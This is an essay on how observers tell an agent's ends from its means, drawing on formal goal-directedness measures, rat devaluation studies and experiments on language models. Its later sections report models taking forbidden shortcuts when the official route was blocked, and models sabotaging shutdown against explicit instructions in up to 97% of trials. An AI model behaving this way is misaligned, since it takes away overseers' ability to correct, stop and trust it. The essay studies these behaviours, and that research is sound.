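| The lamp and the item | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The lamp, the positions and the direction of movement | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Including the lamp in the utility function improves the prediction for the agent whose goal depends on it and makes no difference for the others. An agent that always goes left has no goal involving keys or coins, and it scores 0 unless the utility function includes the direction of movement. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, as in Shah's construction, so they leave the actions out. For an agent that takes instructions, they recommend including the instruction, just as the lamp belongs in the utility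 function here.

The measure does not separate ends from means. Suppose an agent's choices affect whether it gets outside only by affecting whether it has the key. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for having the key as for being outside. They call the key a pseudo-terminal goal. They suggest that changing the agent's situation might distinguish its true goals from those that only predict its behaviour in the original setting, but they leave this to later work.

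### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation that predicts an agent's behaviour can't rule out strange goals unless the observer also assumes something about how well the agent plans. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour. An agent that fetches the key and walks out may want to be outside and plan well, or it may want to stay in and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should.

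Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By that standard, the perverse account is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, though most people would reject it as absurdly complicated. To turn the sensible account into the perverse one, a programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner.

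Some even stranger accounts are among the simplest. One has a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward, and a reward of 0 for everything. Another has a planner that maximises only immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, which is essentially Shah's function. Each adds only a few lines to a program for the agent's behaviour. No account can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour.

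Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the accounts of someone's preferences that people find reasonable are longer. For example, how much people will pay for goods can depend on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable account would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The results also allow that the shortest program for predicting a chess engine searches for winning moves. That program may be the best predictor, but simplicity does not determine which part of it is the goal and which is the planner.

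Watching the agent in more environments helped when the observer knew how the agent planned, but it doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what behaviour counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. It is less clear what to assume about AI systems. Arghal and colleagues think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet the conditions under which experiments can identify a goal, which include maximising utility optimally and generalising perfectly to new environments.

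### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard object to any attempt to measure goals from behaviour, using the mouse as an example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that doesn't may both wander at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, its movements give no evidence of its goals. A score of 0 in these cases doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and describe their measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about an agent's goals.

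A more serious objection is that the same behaviour can fit many descriptions of the goal, some finer than others. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can separate any two of these, for example by offering protein without the cheese, but only after thinking of both, and there are always more possibilities. A simulation by MacDermott and colleagues has a similar problem. They enlarged an agent's goal from one square of a grid to a strip of up to four. The best policy was to head for the nearest squares in the strip, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted the agent's behaviour better than its actual reward did.

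Rajcic and Søgaard add that the method assumes a single agent. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score describes only how well the observer's way of modelling an agent fits that agent. Several descriptions of an agent's goals may then be equally valid, if each predicts well in its own setting.

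This doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because once an observer has chosen the lamp and the item as the relevant features, an agent that always goes left scores 0, whoever does the calculation. But the observer does choose the features, and also chooses to stop at "cheese" instead of "protein".

### When the description is informative

Calling an agent an "expected-utility maximiser" is informative only to the extent that it rules out behaviour in advance. We can count how much it rules out in the example of the four rooms with keys and doors. Room 1 is locked, room 2 is open, and rooms 3 and 4 are locked but have an open window. The key is 2 steps out of the way in room 3 and 7 steps out of the way in room 4. In each room the agent either takes the key or leaves it, so there are 16 possible patterns. Suppose each step lowers utility by 1, having the key never lowers utility, and being outside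 adds so much utility that the agent always gets out.

| Description of the agent | Patterns that fit, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Only being outside has any worth | 1 |
| Holding the key also has a fixed worth whenever the door is locked | 3 |
| Holding the key has a separate worth in each room | 8 |
| The agent values doing whatever it does in each room | 16 |

If the key has a fixed worth whenever the door is locked, the agent takes it only in room 1 when that worth is below 2, in rooms 1 and 3 when it is between 2 and 7, and in rooms 1, 3 and 4 when it is above 7. This rules out the other 13 of the 16 possible patterns before the agent has done anything, so a utility function can include a context-dependent goal and still be informative. An observer who lets the key's worth vary from room to room can rule out only 8 patterns, and one who lets the agent value its own actions can rule out none,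 because any behaviour can then be described as what the agent values.

All these counts assume that the agent plans correctly. If it could plan in any way at all, even the description in which only being outside has value would fit all 16 patterns.

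## Experiments on animals, people and language models

A rat that presses a lever may do so to get food, or it may have pressed so often that it now presses whenever it sees the lever. To find out which, psychologists make the rat dislike the food and then check whether it still presses, a test called outcome devaluation. Researchers have since tried similar tests on language models, with less clear results.

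### Rats and unwanted food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The rats also received another kind of food that they didn't have to work for. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the other food. Only the first group learned to dislike the food the lever produced, and that group pressed less afterwards, as one would expect if pressing was a means of getting the food.

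Two precautions make the result easier to interpret. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, explains that the rat first has to experience the food in its new, unpleasant state. A rat that still expected to enjoy the food would keep pressing for it, and an observer would mistake an outdated belief for a habit. The experimenters then test the rat with the lever but without food. If presses still produced the unpleasant food, even a rat that pressed out of habit could learn to stop. Without food, the rat has to rely on already knowing that pressing used to bring this food and that the food is now bad.

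Illness changes how much the food is worth to the rat but leaves the lever and its connection to the food unchanged. It is not one of the five interventions on the locked room. Some experimenters instead let the rat eat its fill before the test, which is closer to granting the end.

If the rat presses less, pressing was at least partly a means. The test doesn't show that food itself is an end, since the rat might want the taste or relief from hunger. Continued pressing is harder to interpret. Psychologists usually treat it as a sign of habit, but a rat that enjoyed pressing levers would also continue, like the key-valuer with a key that no longer fits. Making the lever harder to press would help to distinguish habit from enjoyment.

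The result also depends on how much training the rat has had. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies found that rats with moderate training pressed less for devalued food, while rats with much more training kept pressing as before. The paper models this as a compromise between two ways of choosing. Working out what an action will lead to is accurate but slower than following a habit, which doesn't adjust when the food loses its value.

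Other experiments don't fit a simple rule that practice turns means into habits. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days to press a lever for food. Before the test, the rats spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food the lever delivered. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less if they had eaten the lever's food. Rats trained for 2 days can hardly have been pressing out of long habit, but they may not yet have learned which food the lever brings.

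A clear signal can speed up the loss of sensitivity to devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats were sensitive after one session but insensitive after six. By contrast, in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less, on average, if they had just had free access to it. With more training, some of these rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less, so a group result can hide differences between individuals.

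The way presses were rewarded may explain part of the disagreement. In the alcohol experiment, each press had the same chance of producing a reward, so a rat that pressed twice as often got about twice as much. Iguchi et al. made a reward available about once a minute on average, however fast the rat pressed. Habits seem to form more readily when, as in this second case, pressing faster makes little difference to how much the rat gets. To tell whether lever-pressing is a means, an observer therefore needs to know the animal's history as well as its response to the test.

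### How people interpret a change of direction

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, studied observers instead of agents. They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals, and compared people's judgements about its goal with the predictions of three models. Each model inferred the goal from the figure's route, on the assumption that the route was fairly efficient. One model gave the figure a single goal for the whole journey, another let it change its goal on the way, and the third let it pass through a subgoal before heading for its final goal.

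A made-up example shows how much the inferred goal depends on the model. Suppose a figure's goal is either A or B, and each step takes it towards its goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other place with probability 0.2. It takes six steps towards A and then two towards B. If it has had one goal throughout, the odds are 4⁶ ÷ 4² = 256 to 1 that the goal is A, in which case the last two steps were mistakes. If its goal has a 10% chance of switching before each new step, the probability that it now wants B is about 72%. On the subgoal model, it may have wanted B all along and gone to A first because it needed something there.

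The three models explain the same path differently, as a mistake, a change of ends, or a means followed by an end. None of them matched people's judgements best in every experiment. The changing-goal model did best when people said what the figure was after at a particular moment. The subgoal model did best when people watched earlier journeys and then predicted a new one. People seem to adjust their assumptions about goals to the question and the evidence, which may be how they manage even though behaviour can't show which single assumption is correct.

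The experiments test how people attribute goals, but they cannot test whether the attributions are correct, because an animated figure has no goals. The changing-goal model also lets goals switch at random moments, regardless of the figure's surroundings, whereas a context-dependent goal would depend on those surroundings.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues built grids very similar to the two rooms with the key and the door. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model chosen partly for its manageable size. They drew each grid in text characters, told the model to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and asked it for one move at a time.

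When a locked door blocked the way, the model took the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the researchers removed the door, it took the key in only 17% of runs. It therefore usually ignored the key when the key was useless, as it would if the key were only a means to reaching the goal. If it had followed a strict rule of taking every key in sight, it would have taken the key in every run in both grids.

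The 17% still needs an explanation. In the grid without a door, only about 3% of the model's moves were wrong, meaning they were not on a shortest path to the goal, but 75% of those went towards the key. The 75% may overstate the key's attraction, because one decision to fetch the key produces several wrong moves towards it, and some mistaken moves would bring the model closer to the key by chance.

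A third grid had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no interest in keys and no other reason to prefer one path would choose each half the time. The researchers also ran the grids without the key, which could have shown whether the model preferred that path anyway. They report how much the routes with and without the key overlapped, but not how often the model took that path when the key was absent.

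The formula for a partly random agent can be used to estimate how strong a liking for keys would have to be. With λ = 1, taking the key 67.3% of the time when it took no extra steps implies that the key is worth log(0.673 ÷ 0.327) = 0.72. Taking it 17% of the time implies that fetching it was worse than leaving it by log(0.83 ÷ 0.17) = 1.59. A constant liking of 0.72 would fit both results if the detour lowered utility by 2.31. A weak end could therefore produce this behaviour, but the fit doesn't establish that the model has one, because the account has two adjustable numbers and only two results to fit. The grids also differed in other ways, since 97% of the model's moves were right in the grid without a door and only 76% in the one with two paths.

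It is at least as plausible that the model sometimes fetched the key because it wrongly inferred that the key was necessary. Even in grids with no door, its instructions explained how keys and doors work and stressed that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door. The researchers had also set the model to low reasoning effort, because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning on large, crowded grids.

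Arghal and colleagues suggest something closer to a habit. The model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and may not always have suppressed that association in favour of the goal in its instructions. An experimenter could test these explanations by changing the instructions and the objects' names. If the model stopped collecting keys once the instructions no longer mentioned them, the most likely cause would be a misunderstanding. If it collected objects called keys but ignored identical objects with another name, the association would be more likely. The evidence that collecting keys was an end would be stronger if the model kept doing it under both changes and also found new ways to reach keys when something blocked its path.

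The researchers looked for mistaken beliefs more directly, in grids without keys. They trained classifiers to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, then checked the model's wrong moves against that map. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than from pursuing a different goal. But the reconstructed maps are rough, and even an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%).

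### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to a direct test of means by changing whether an action was useful while keeping it permitted. The researchers gave ten language models seven computing jobs that an office assistant might do, such as checking an audit report or keeping a service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. They wrote eight versions of each job and ran each version three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per version.

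The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the results for six of the versions. The paper reports most of these results as differences in percentage points, which convert to whole numbers of runs.

| Version of the job | Runs in which models took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the job is critical | 4 |
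| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The two permitted versions differed in whether the shortcut helped with the job. Models took it in 17 runs when it helped and in only 1 when it didn't. A model that valued the shortcut for its own sake, or followed a rule of taking it whenever it was available, should have kept taking it. So the models seem to have taken the shortcut mainly as a means of finishing the job.

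Blocking the official procedure raised the number from 4 to 37, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Instead of offering the models another route, this test closed the one they would otherwise have used, and some of them switched to the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the block and the ability to get round it were tied together in these jobs, so the size of the increase may not carry over to other jobs.

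Calling the job critical made no difference, which is consistent with the shortcut being a means of finishing. The official procedure still worked in that version, so the models could finish without the shortcut, and the job's importance gave them no reason to prefer one route over the other. If the official procedure were blocked, making the job critical should make the shortcut more attractive, but none of the eight versions combined these two conditions.

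The goal of finishing the job doesn't explain all of the models' choices. In 173 of the 210 blocked runs, they did not take the forbidden shortcut, and they completed only 12% of those jobs. In one blocked job, for example, GLM-5.1 used the shortcut, but GPT-5.5 tried the official steps, reported what remained to be done and stopped. MacDermott's imagined AI researcher likewise leaves the server alone. Following rules might be another end that outweighs finishing the job, or forbidden actions might not come up as options.

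Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three language models review the records of the 86 runs. The reviewers judged that in 83 of them the tested model took a shortcut in order to do the job. In 78 of those 83, the tested model's comments connected the shortcut with the job, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. Both findings suggest that the shortcut was a means. However, no person has validated the classifications, and a model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate.

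Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The 210 runs of each version are therefore far from 210 independent tests, and the drop from 17 to 1 may not hold for other models or jobs.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers repeated three of the blocked jobs with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 when the models could instead report the problem and have the report accepted as a finished job. This fits the idea that the shortcut was a means, since the models now had another way to finish. But a reminder of the rules also reduced the number to 4, without offering another way to finish. The models were evidently sensitive both to what the shortcut achieved and to how clearly they had been told not to use it.

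### Resistance to being shut down

The same two influences appear in research on whether language models try to avoid shutdown. An AI system that resists shutdown may be pursuing survival as an end, or only as a means of finishing its work.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* examined an environment in which a model solves a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will shut it down, so it can't both comply and finish the task. The Google DeepMind team counted a response as compliance only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. With 1,000 runs of each version, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved as follows:

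| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It may be shut down and must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous because they required the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, without specifying which mattered more. When the model didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. Under the clarified instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied fully.

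The third row alone doesn't prove that the model places no value on survival, because following instructions may matter more to it. The last row is better evidence. There the model has already achieved its apparent end by submitting its answers, so shutdown would prevent only its own continuation. If it valued that enough to disobey an instruction, it should still have resisted. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. A mild preference for survival that always gives way to instructions would fit all five rows, and the team says the results don't rule one out.

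The model also may not have treated the threat as real. In the version with a 16% failure rate, the model raised the possibility in 89% of the failures that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve. A model that treats outwitting the message as the real task will resist for reasons unrelated to survival.

Clear instructions don't always stop models from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected the results, as the DeepMind team would expect. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally sets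 a model's general rules.

The results differ on how easily instructions stop the behaviour, but they may agree on its purpose. Schlatter and colleagues describe the models as interfering with shutdown to complete the task. On this account, even the models that ignored the instruction treated survival as a means, and they gave finishing the task more weight than obeying. The 97% figure is therefore stronger evidence that some models disregard instructions than that they want to survive.

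Two participants in the discussion under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* disagreed about what the results mean for other situations. One distinguished a narrow form of instrumental reasoning, where a model resists shutdown because it would stop the current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow form explained the results and that the experiment gave little evidence for the general one. The other saw no need for the distinction, and argued that a model that can work out that shutdown would stop one task can work out the same for many others. On this view, obeying a clear instruction shows only that following instructions currently matters more to the model. Both accept that the model treats survival as a means in this environment. Finding out how widely it will apply the same reasoning would require tests with different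 tasks and different obstacles to them.

### Do stated preferences hold across contexts?

Researchers have also asked language models which of two outcomes they prefer, repeated this for many pairs, and looked for utilities that would explain the choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with 23 models. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper presents these results as evidence that language models develop value systems that guide their actions.

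Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when the model is doing another task. They asked five models to make the choices in isolation or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. The models chose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, saved lives and disasters, and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

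The order of the outcomes was similar in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the difference, since random error pushes the highest and lowest estimates apart. Between two typical contexts, the rates differed by a factor of about 1.55.

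In a related experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that one model's choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of cases. Paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in 10% of cases, and changing how randomly the model chose its words produced them in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between contexts.

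These results leave open whether the models' ends changed with the context or only their means, because writing a Reddit post also changes what a choice leads to. A model whose only end was to write something suitable would pick one option for a Reddit post and another for a school essay, just as the walker takes an umbrella one day and leaves it at home the next. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

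*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between names, cities or numbers in many wordings, some of which reversed the models' apparent preferences. When asked which of two items they would "put first", the models overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet or on the number line. They were probably answering a question about order rather than expressing a different preference.

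A model can also give inconsistent answers when it estimates somebody else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical estimates of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for something. For flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function could closely reproduce the answers. The results show that a model's judgements can fail to fit one utility function without any change in its own ends, though the study did not directly measure what the models want.

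If a preference between outcomes reflects an end, it should also affect what the model does to bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in an experiment similar in form to outcome devaluation. They first measured seven models' preferences between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

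Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. When the researchers added a direct appeal to work hard, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", the figure was 61.2%. These results show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it.

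The models' rankings of outcomes do not seem to be ends that guide their writing. Similarly, if a rat worked equally hard for food it liked and food it disliked, we would conclude that its preferences did not guide its effort. The models' preferences might still be ends that they have only when someone asks them to choose, which would make those ends context-dependent in the strict sense. Or the preferences might be ways of answering a certain type of question, regardless of what the answer brings about. A utility function would fit the choices equally well in both cases.

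A third possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, and so saw no connection between good writing and the promised outcome. The offer did have some effect, since the judges preferred the models' entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time when winning would fund a harmful cause. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poorer work might be a learned response to harmful content rather than a sign that the models believed the offer. Giving the models a prize they could see being paid out over several rounds would better test whether they work for what they say they prefer.

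## When a means comes to be pursued for itself

Some of the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted had first learned to press it to eat. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives in general develop in a similar way, growing out of earlier motives but no longer depending on them. He called this functional autonomy. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living, and still long for the sea years later as a wealthy banker. A musician may start practising because somebody insulted his playing, and still love the instrument long after the insult has stopped bothering him. Allport compared such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. If he was right, the same goal can be a means at one time and an end at another.

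His everyday examples don't show that a means became an end. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* notes that the same thing can be valuable both as a means and in itself. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage, when it was also his living. If he did, becoming rich only revealed an end he already had. Or he may miss the company of other sailors, in which case the sea is still a means. To show that a means became an end, an observer needs evidence from before the change, for example that the young sailor would have taken a job on land for the same pay.

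Allport's example of a reluctant mother comes closer. At first she is indifferent to her child, or even hates him, and looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in her old age. Years later he is a disgrace and a drain on her money, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, yet she stands by him. Her original reasons no longer apply or now count against helping him. But Allport is describing a type he expects readers to recognise rather than a recorded case.

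Allport also cites experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean the ears. A month after the start they were still doing so very often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. These results show that behaviour can outlast its use, but a habit would explain them just as well as a new end, and Allport uses the same name for both.

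### Practice and unfinished skills

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means turned into motives through use, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet people mostly walk to get somewhere and dress to be dressed. Allport accepted the point and revised his theory to say that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner is eager to master driving, but once these come easily, they go back to being means. Art, science and craftsmanship remain motives because nobody ever finishes perfecting them.

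The revision explains why people don't come to value putting on their socks for its own sake, and it means that a goal can change from a means to an end or back again. But it fits some of Allport's own evidence badly, because a rat scratching its ear has no skill left to perfect.

Computer programs can also pursue a means beyond its usefulness. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained on a maze game in which it earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though at least half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the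 keys it was already carrying.

Training had given the program no reason to distinguish wanting keys from wanting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and considers which mazes would reveal the difference. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a player that valued keys for their own sake would usually collect them somewhat too early but still open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it would usually make long detours for keys and delay opening the chests. The original program isn't clearly a case of functional autonomy, however, because it may never have wanted keys as a means. It may have been drawn to them from the beginning because getting one was so often followed by reward.

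### Ngo's view: goals that are hard to replace

Research on instrumental goals in AI systems deals with how these goals arise and how to limit them. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) criticises this research for largely neglecting what kind of thing an instrumental goal is. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that the usual distinction between ends and means is confused.

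He makes his case with an analogy to genes. Suppose someone called the genes for chlorophyll "terminal" and a plant's other genes "instrumental". They would correctly predict that the other genes evolve in ways that help pass the chlorophyll genes on. But chlorophyll has no special status in evolution. Its genes persist because they came early, later genes had to be compatible with them, and replacing them now would break too much that depends on them.

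Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched, and people develop further strategies to serve them. An observer could describe which goals control which others and how easily each can be replaced, without assuming that some goals are ends by nature. On this view, the sailor's love of the sea differs from his wish to catch a particular train only in how much else in his life now depends on it.

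One participant in the same discussion replied that some goals, such as eating chocolate or staying alive, are plainly terminal. Someone who eats spinach only for their health relies on the belief that it is healthy, so their goal is mistaken if that belief is false. Liking the taste of spinach or chocolate requires no such belief and can't be mistaken in that way. Another participant thought that Ngo's account also made false predictions if it was supposed to cover all human values, since many people never grow to love their jobs, and people often love an activity the first time they try it, before any strategy has had time to become a goal in itself.

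How easily a goal can be replaced is a separate question from whether it depends on a belief about what it achieves. Earning money is deeply embedded in most people's lives, but they would quickly give it up if money stopped buying anything. A craving for chocolate may pass in ten minutes, but while it lasts it doesn't depend on any belief about what chocolate is good for. So even if Ngo is right about how goals become entrenched, it doesn't follow that ends and means differ only in degree.

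Ngo's argument is stronger against the idea that every goal must be wholly an end or wholly a means. The formal models already allow a goal to be partly both. In the room where a spring pulls the key back, an agent that took the key 65% of the time valued taking it partly for its own sake and partly for what it led to. But those models keep the two parts fixed, whereas Ngo claims that they change as an agent develops.

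### Wentworth and Lorell's view: a means leaves room for other goals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, take nearly the opposite position. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake, and so wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go out and get some. If the oven melts in the meantime, or the baker smashes the eggs in the rush to the shop, there will be no cake. As a means to the cake, getting cocoa therefore has unstated limits, because the baker must not make the other steps much harder.

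This predicts a difference in behaviour. Somebody who wanted only cocoa powder would have no reason to protect the eggs. An observer could therefore look at what an agent avoids damaging as well as what it pursues.

The test can show that an agent has something else to protect, but not that the key is only a means. Suppose the agent in the locked room can save a step by wrenching the key off its hook, but doing so would bend the key so that it no longer opened the door. An agent that valued only the key would wrench it off. An agent that wanted only to be outside would lift it off carefully, but so would an agent that valued both, because being stuck inside would be far worse for it than taking the extra step. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay explains the cake similarly, saying that the baker has several subgoals and none is important enough to override the others.

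In the essay's other example, a chef whose end is the restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake because a customer has ordered one. Not knowing what later customers will order, the chef avoids wasting ingredients and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish, and the chef leaves them available because the cake is only a means. A chef whose end was the cake might seize them all at the start.

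Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs an end at all. An AI system whose highest goals were the same kind as the chef's might avoid interfering with other people's plans, whatever those were. They hope such a system would be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down.

One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, so the example doesn't show that means are friendly in themselves. Wentworth replied that the essay is about goals, not the agents who pursue them. He hopes that many different ends impose roughly the same limits on their means, so an agent could respect the limits without knowing the end. He admitted that this was still a "hand-wavy mental picture".

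One commenter found the idea interesting but doubted that agents often work this way. A baker can check each step against the cake, which requires having an end. Fixed limits avoid the checking, but he expected them either to fail or to stop the agent from doing much. Another commenter pointed out that a head chef may close the whole restaurant for renovation, which ruins the other chefs' immediate plans for the sake of the shared end. Others noted that the argument does not hold between enemies, who have reason to obstruct each other's goals. These objections do not affect the cake example, because it concerns one person's steps towards one end. The proposal to do without ends depends on a similarity between limits that nobody has yet demonstrated.

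### Goals as a graph

Another reply under the essay describes goals as points in a graph, with an arrow from each goal to whatever it serves, such as from cocoa powder to the cake. A means has at least one outgoing arrow, and an end has none. Ends and means then differ in their position in the graph and need not be different kinds of thing. This view keeps the distinction that Ngo wants to drop without requiring the deeper difference that Wentworth and Lorell propose.

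It also shows what an agent without ends would be like. If every goal has an arrow leading out and there are finitely many goals, following the arrows must eventually lead back to a goal already passed. The commenter's example is a video game in which a player kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters. He suspects that for a human player the circle still leads to a further goal, such as a basic desire for achievement.

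The model of reward and value explains why it would have to. Suppose that killing monsters is worth nothing in itself and gaining experience is worth nothing in itself, and each leads only to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9,

V(monsters) = 0.9 × V(experience) and V(experience) = 0.9 × V(monsters).

So V(monsters) = 0.81 × V(monsters), which is true only if V(monsters) is 0. If everything in the circle is only a means, the player has no reason to start playing. If a player chooses the game over other things, either something in or beyond the circle must be worth having for itself, or the player is acting from habit.

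The graph has two weaknesses. A goal with an arrow leading out may also be an end, as with a carpenter who is paid for careful work but would do it carefully anyway. The graph also shows the arrows at only one moment, so it doesn't show what will happen if one is removed. When the carpenter's customers stop paying for quality, the arrow from careful work to income disappears. The carpenter may then stop working carefully, continue for a while even though careful work is neither a means nor an end, or keep doing it for its own sake.

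### Three courses over time

These outcomes develop differently over time. An agent drops a pure means once it learns that the means is useless. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, this is what normally happens with plans people make themselves, which they rarely lose track of. A habit continues after the agent learns that it is useless, until it fades or the agent notices and corrects it. An agent keeps pursuing an end even at a loss it accepts, as Allport's good workman does when he keeps to his standards although shoddy building pays better.

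Suppose three agents have needed a key to open a door every morning for years, and one night somebody replaces the lock with a plain handle. The first wants the key only to open the door, and discovers the handle within a few days. The second takes the key out of habit, and the chance that it does so halves every 10 days. The third has come to value having the key. The table shows how likely each agent is to take the key.

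| | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is only a means | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking the key is a habit | 100% | 50% | 13% |
| Having the key is an end | 100% | 100% | 100% |

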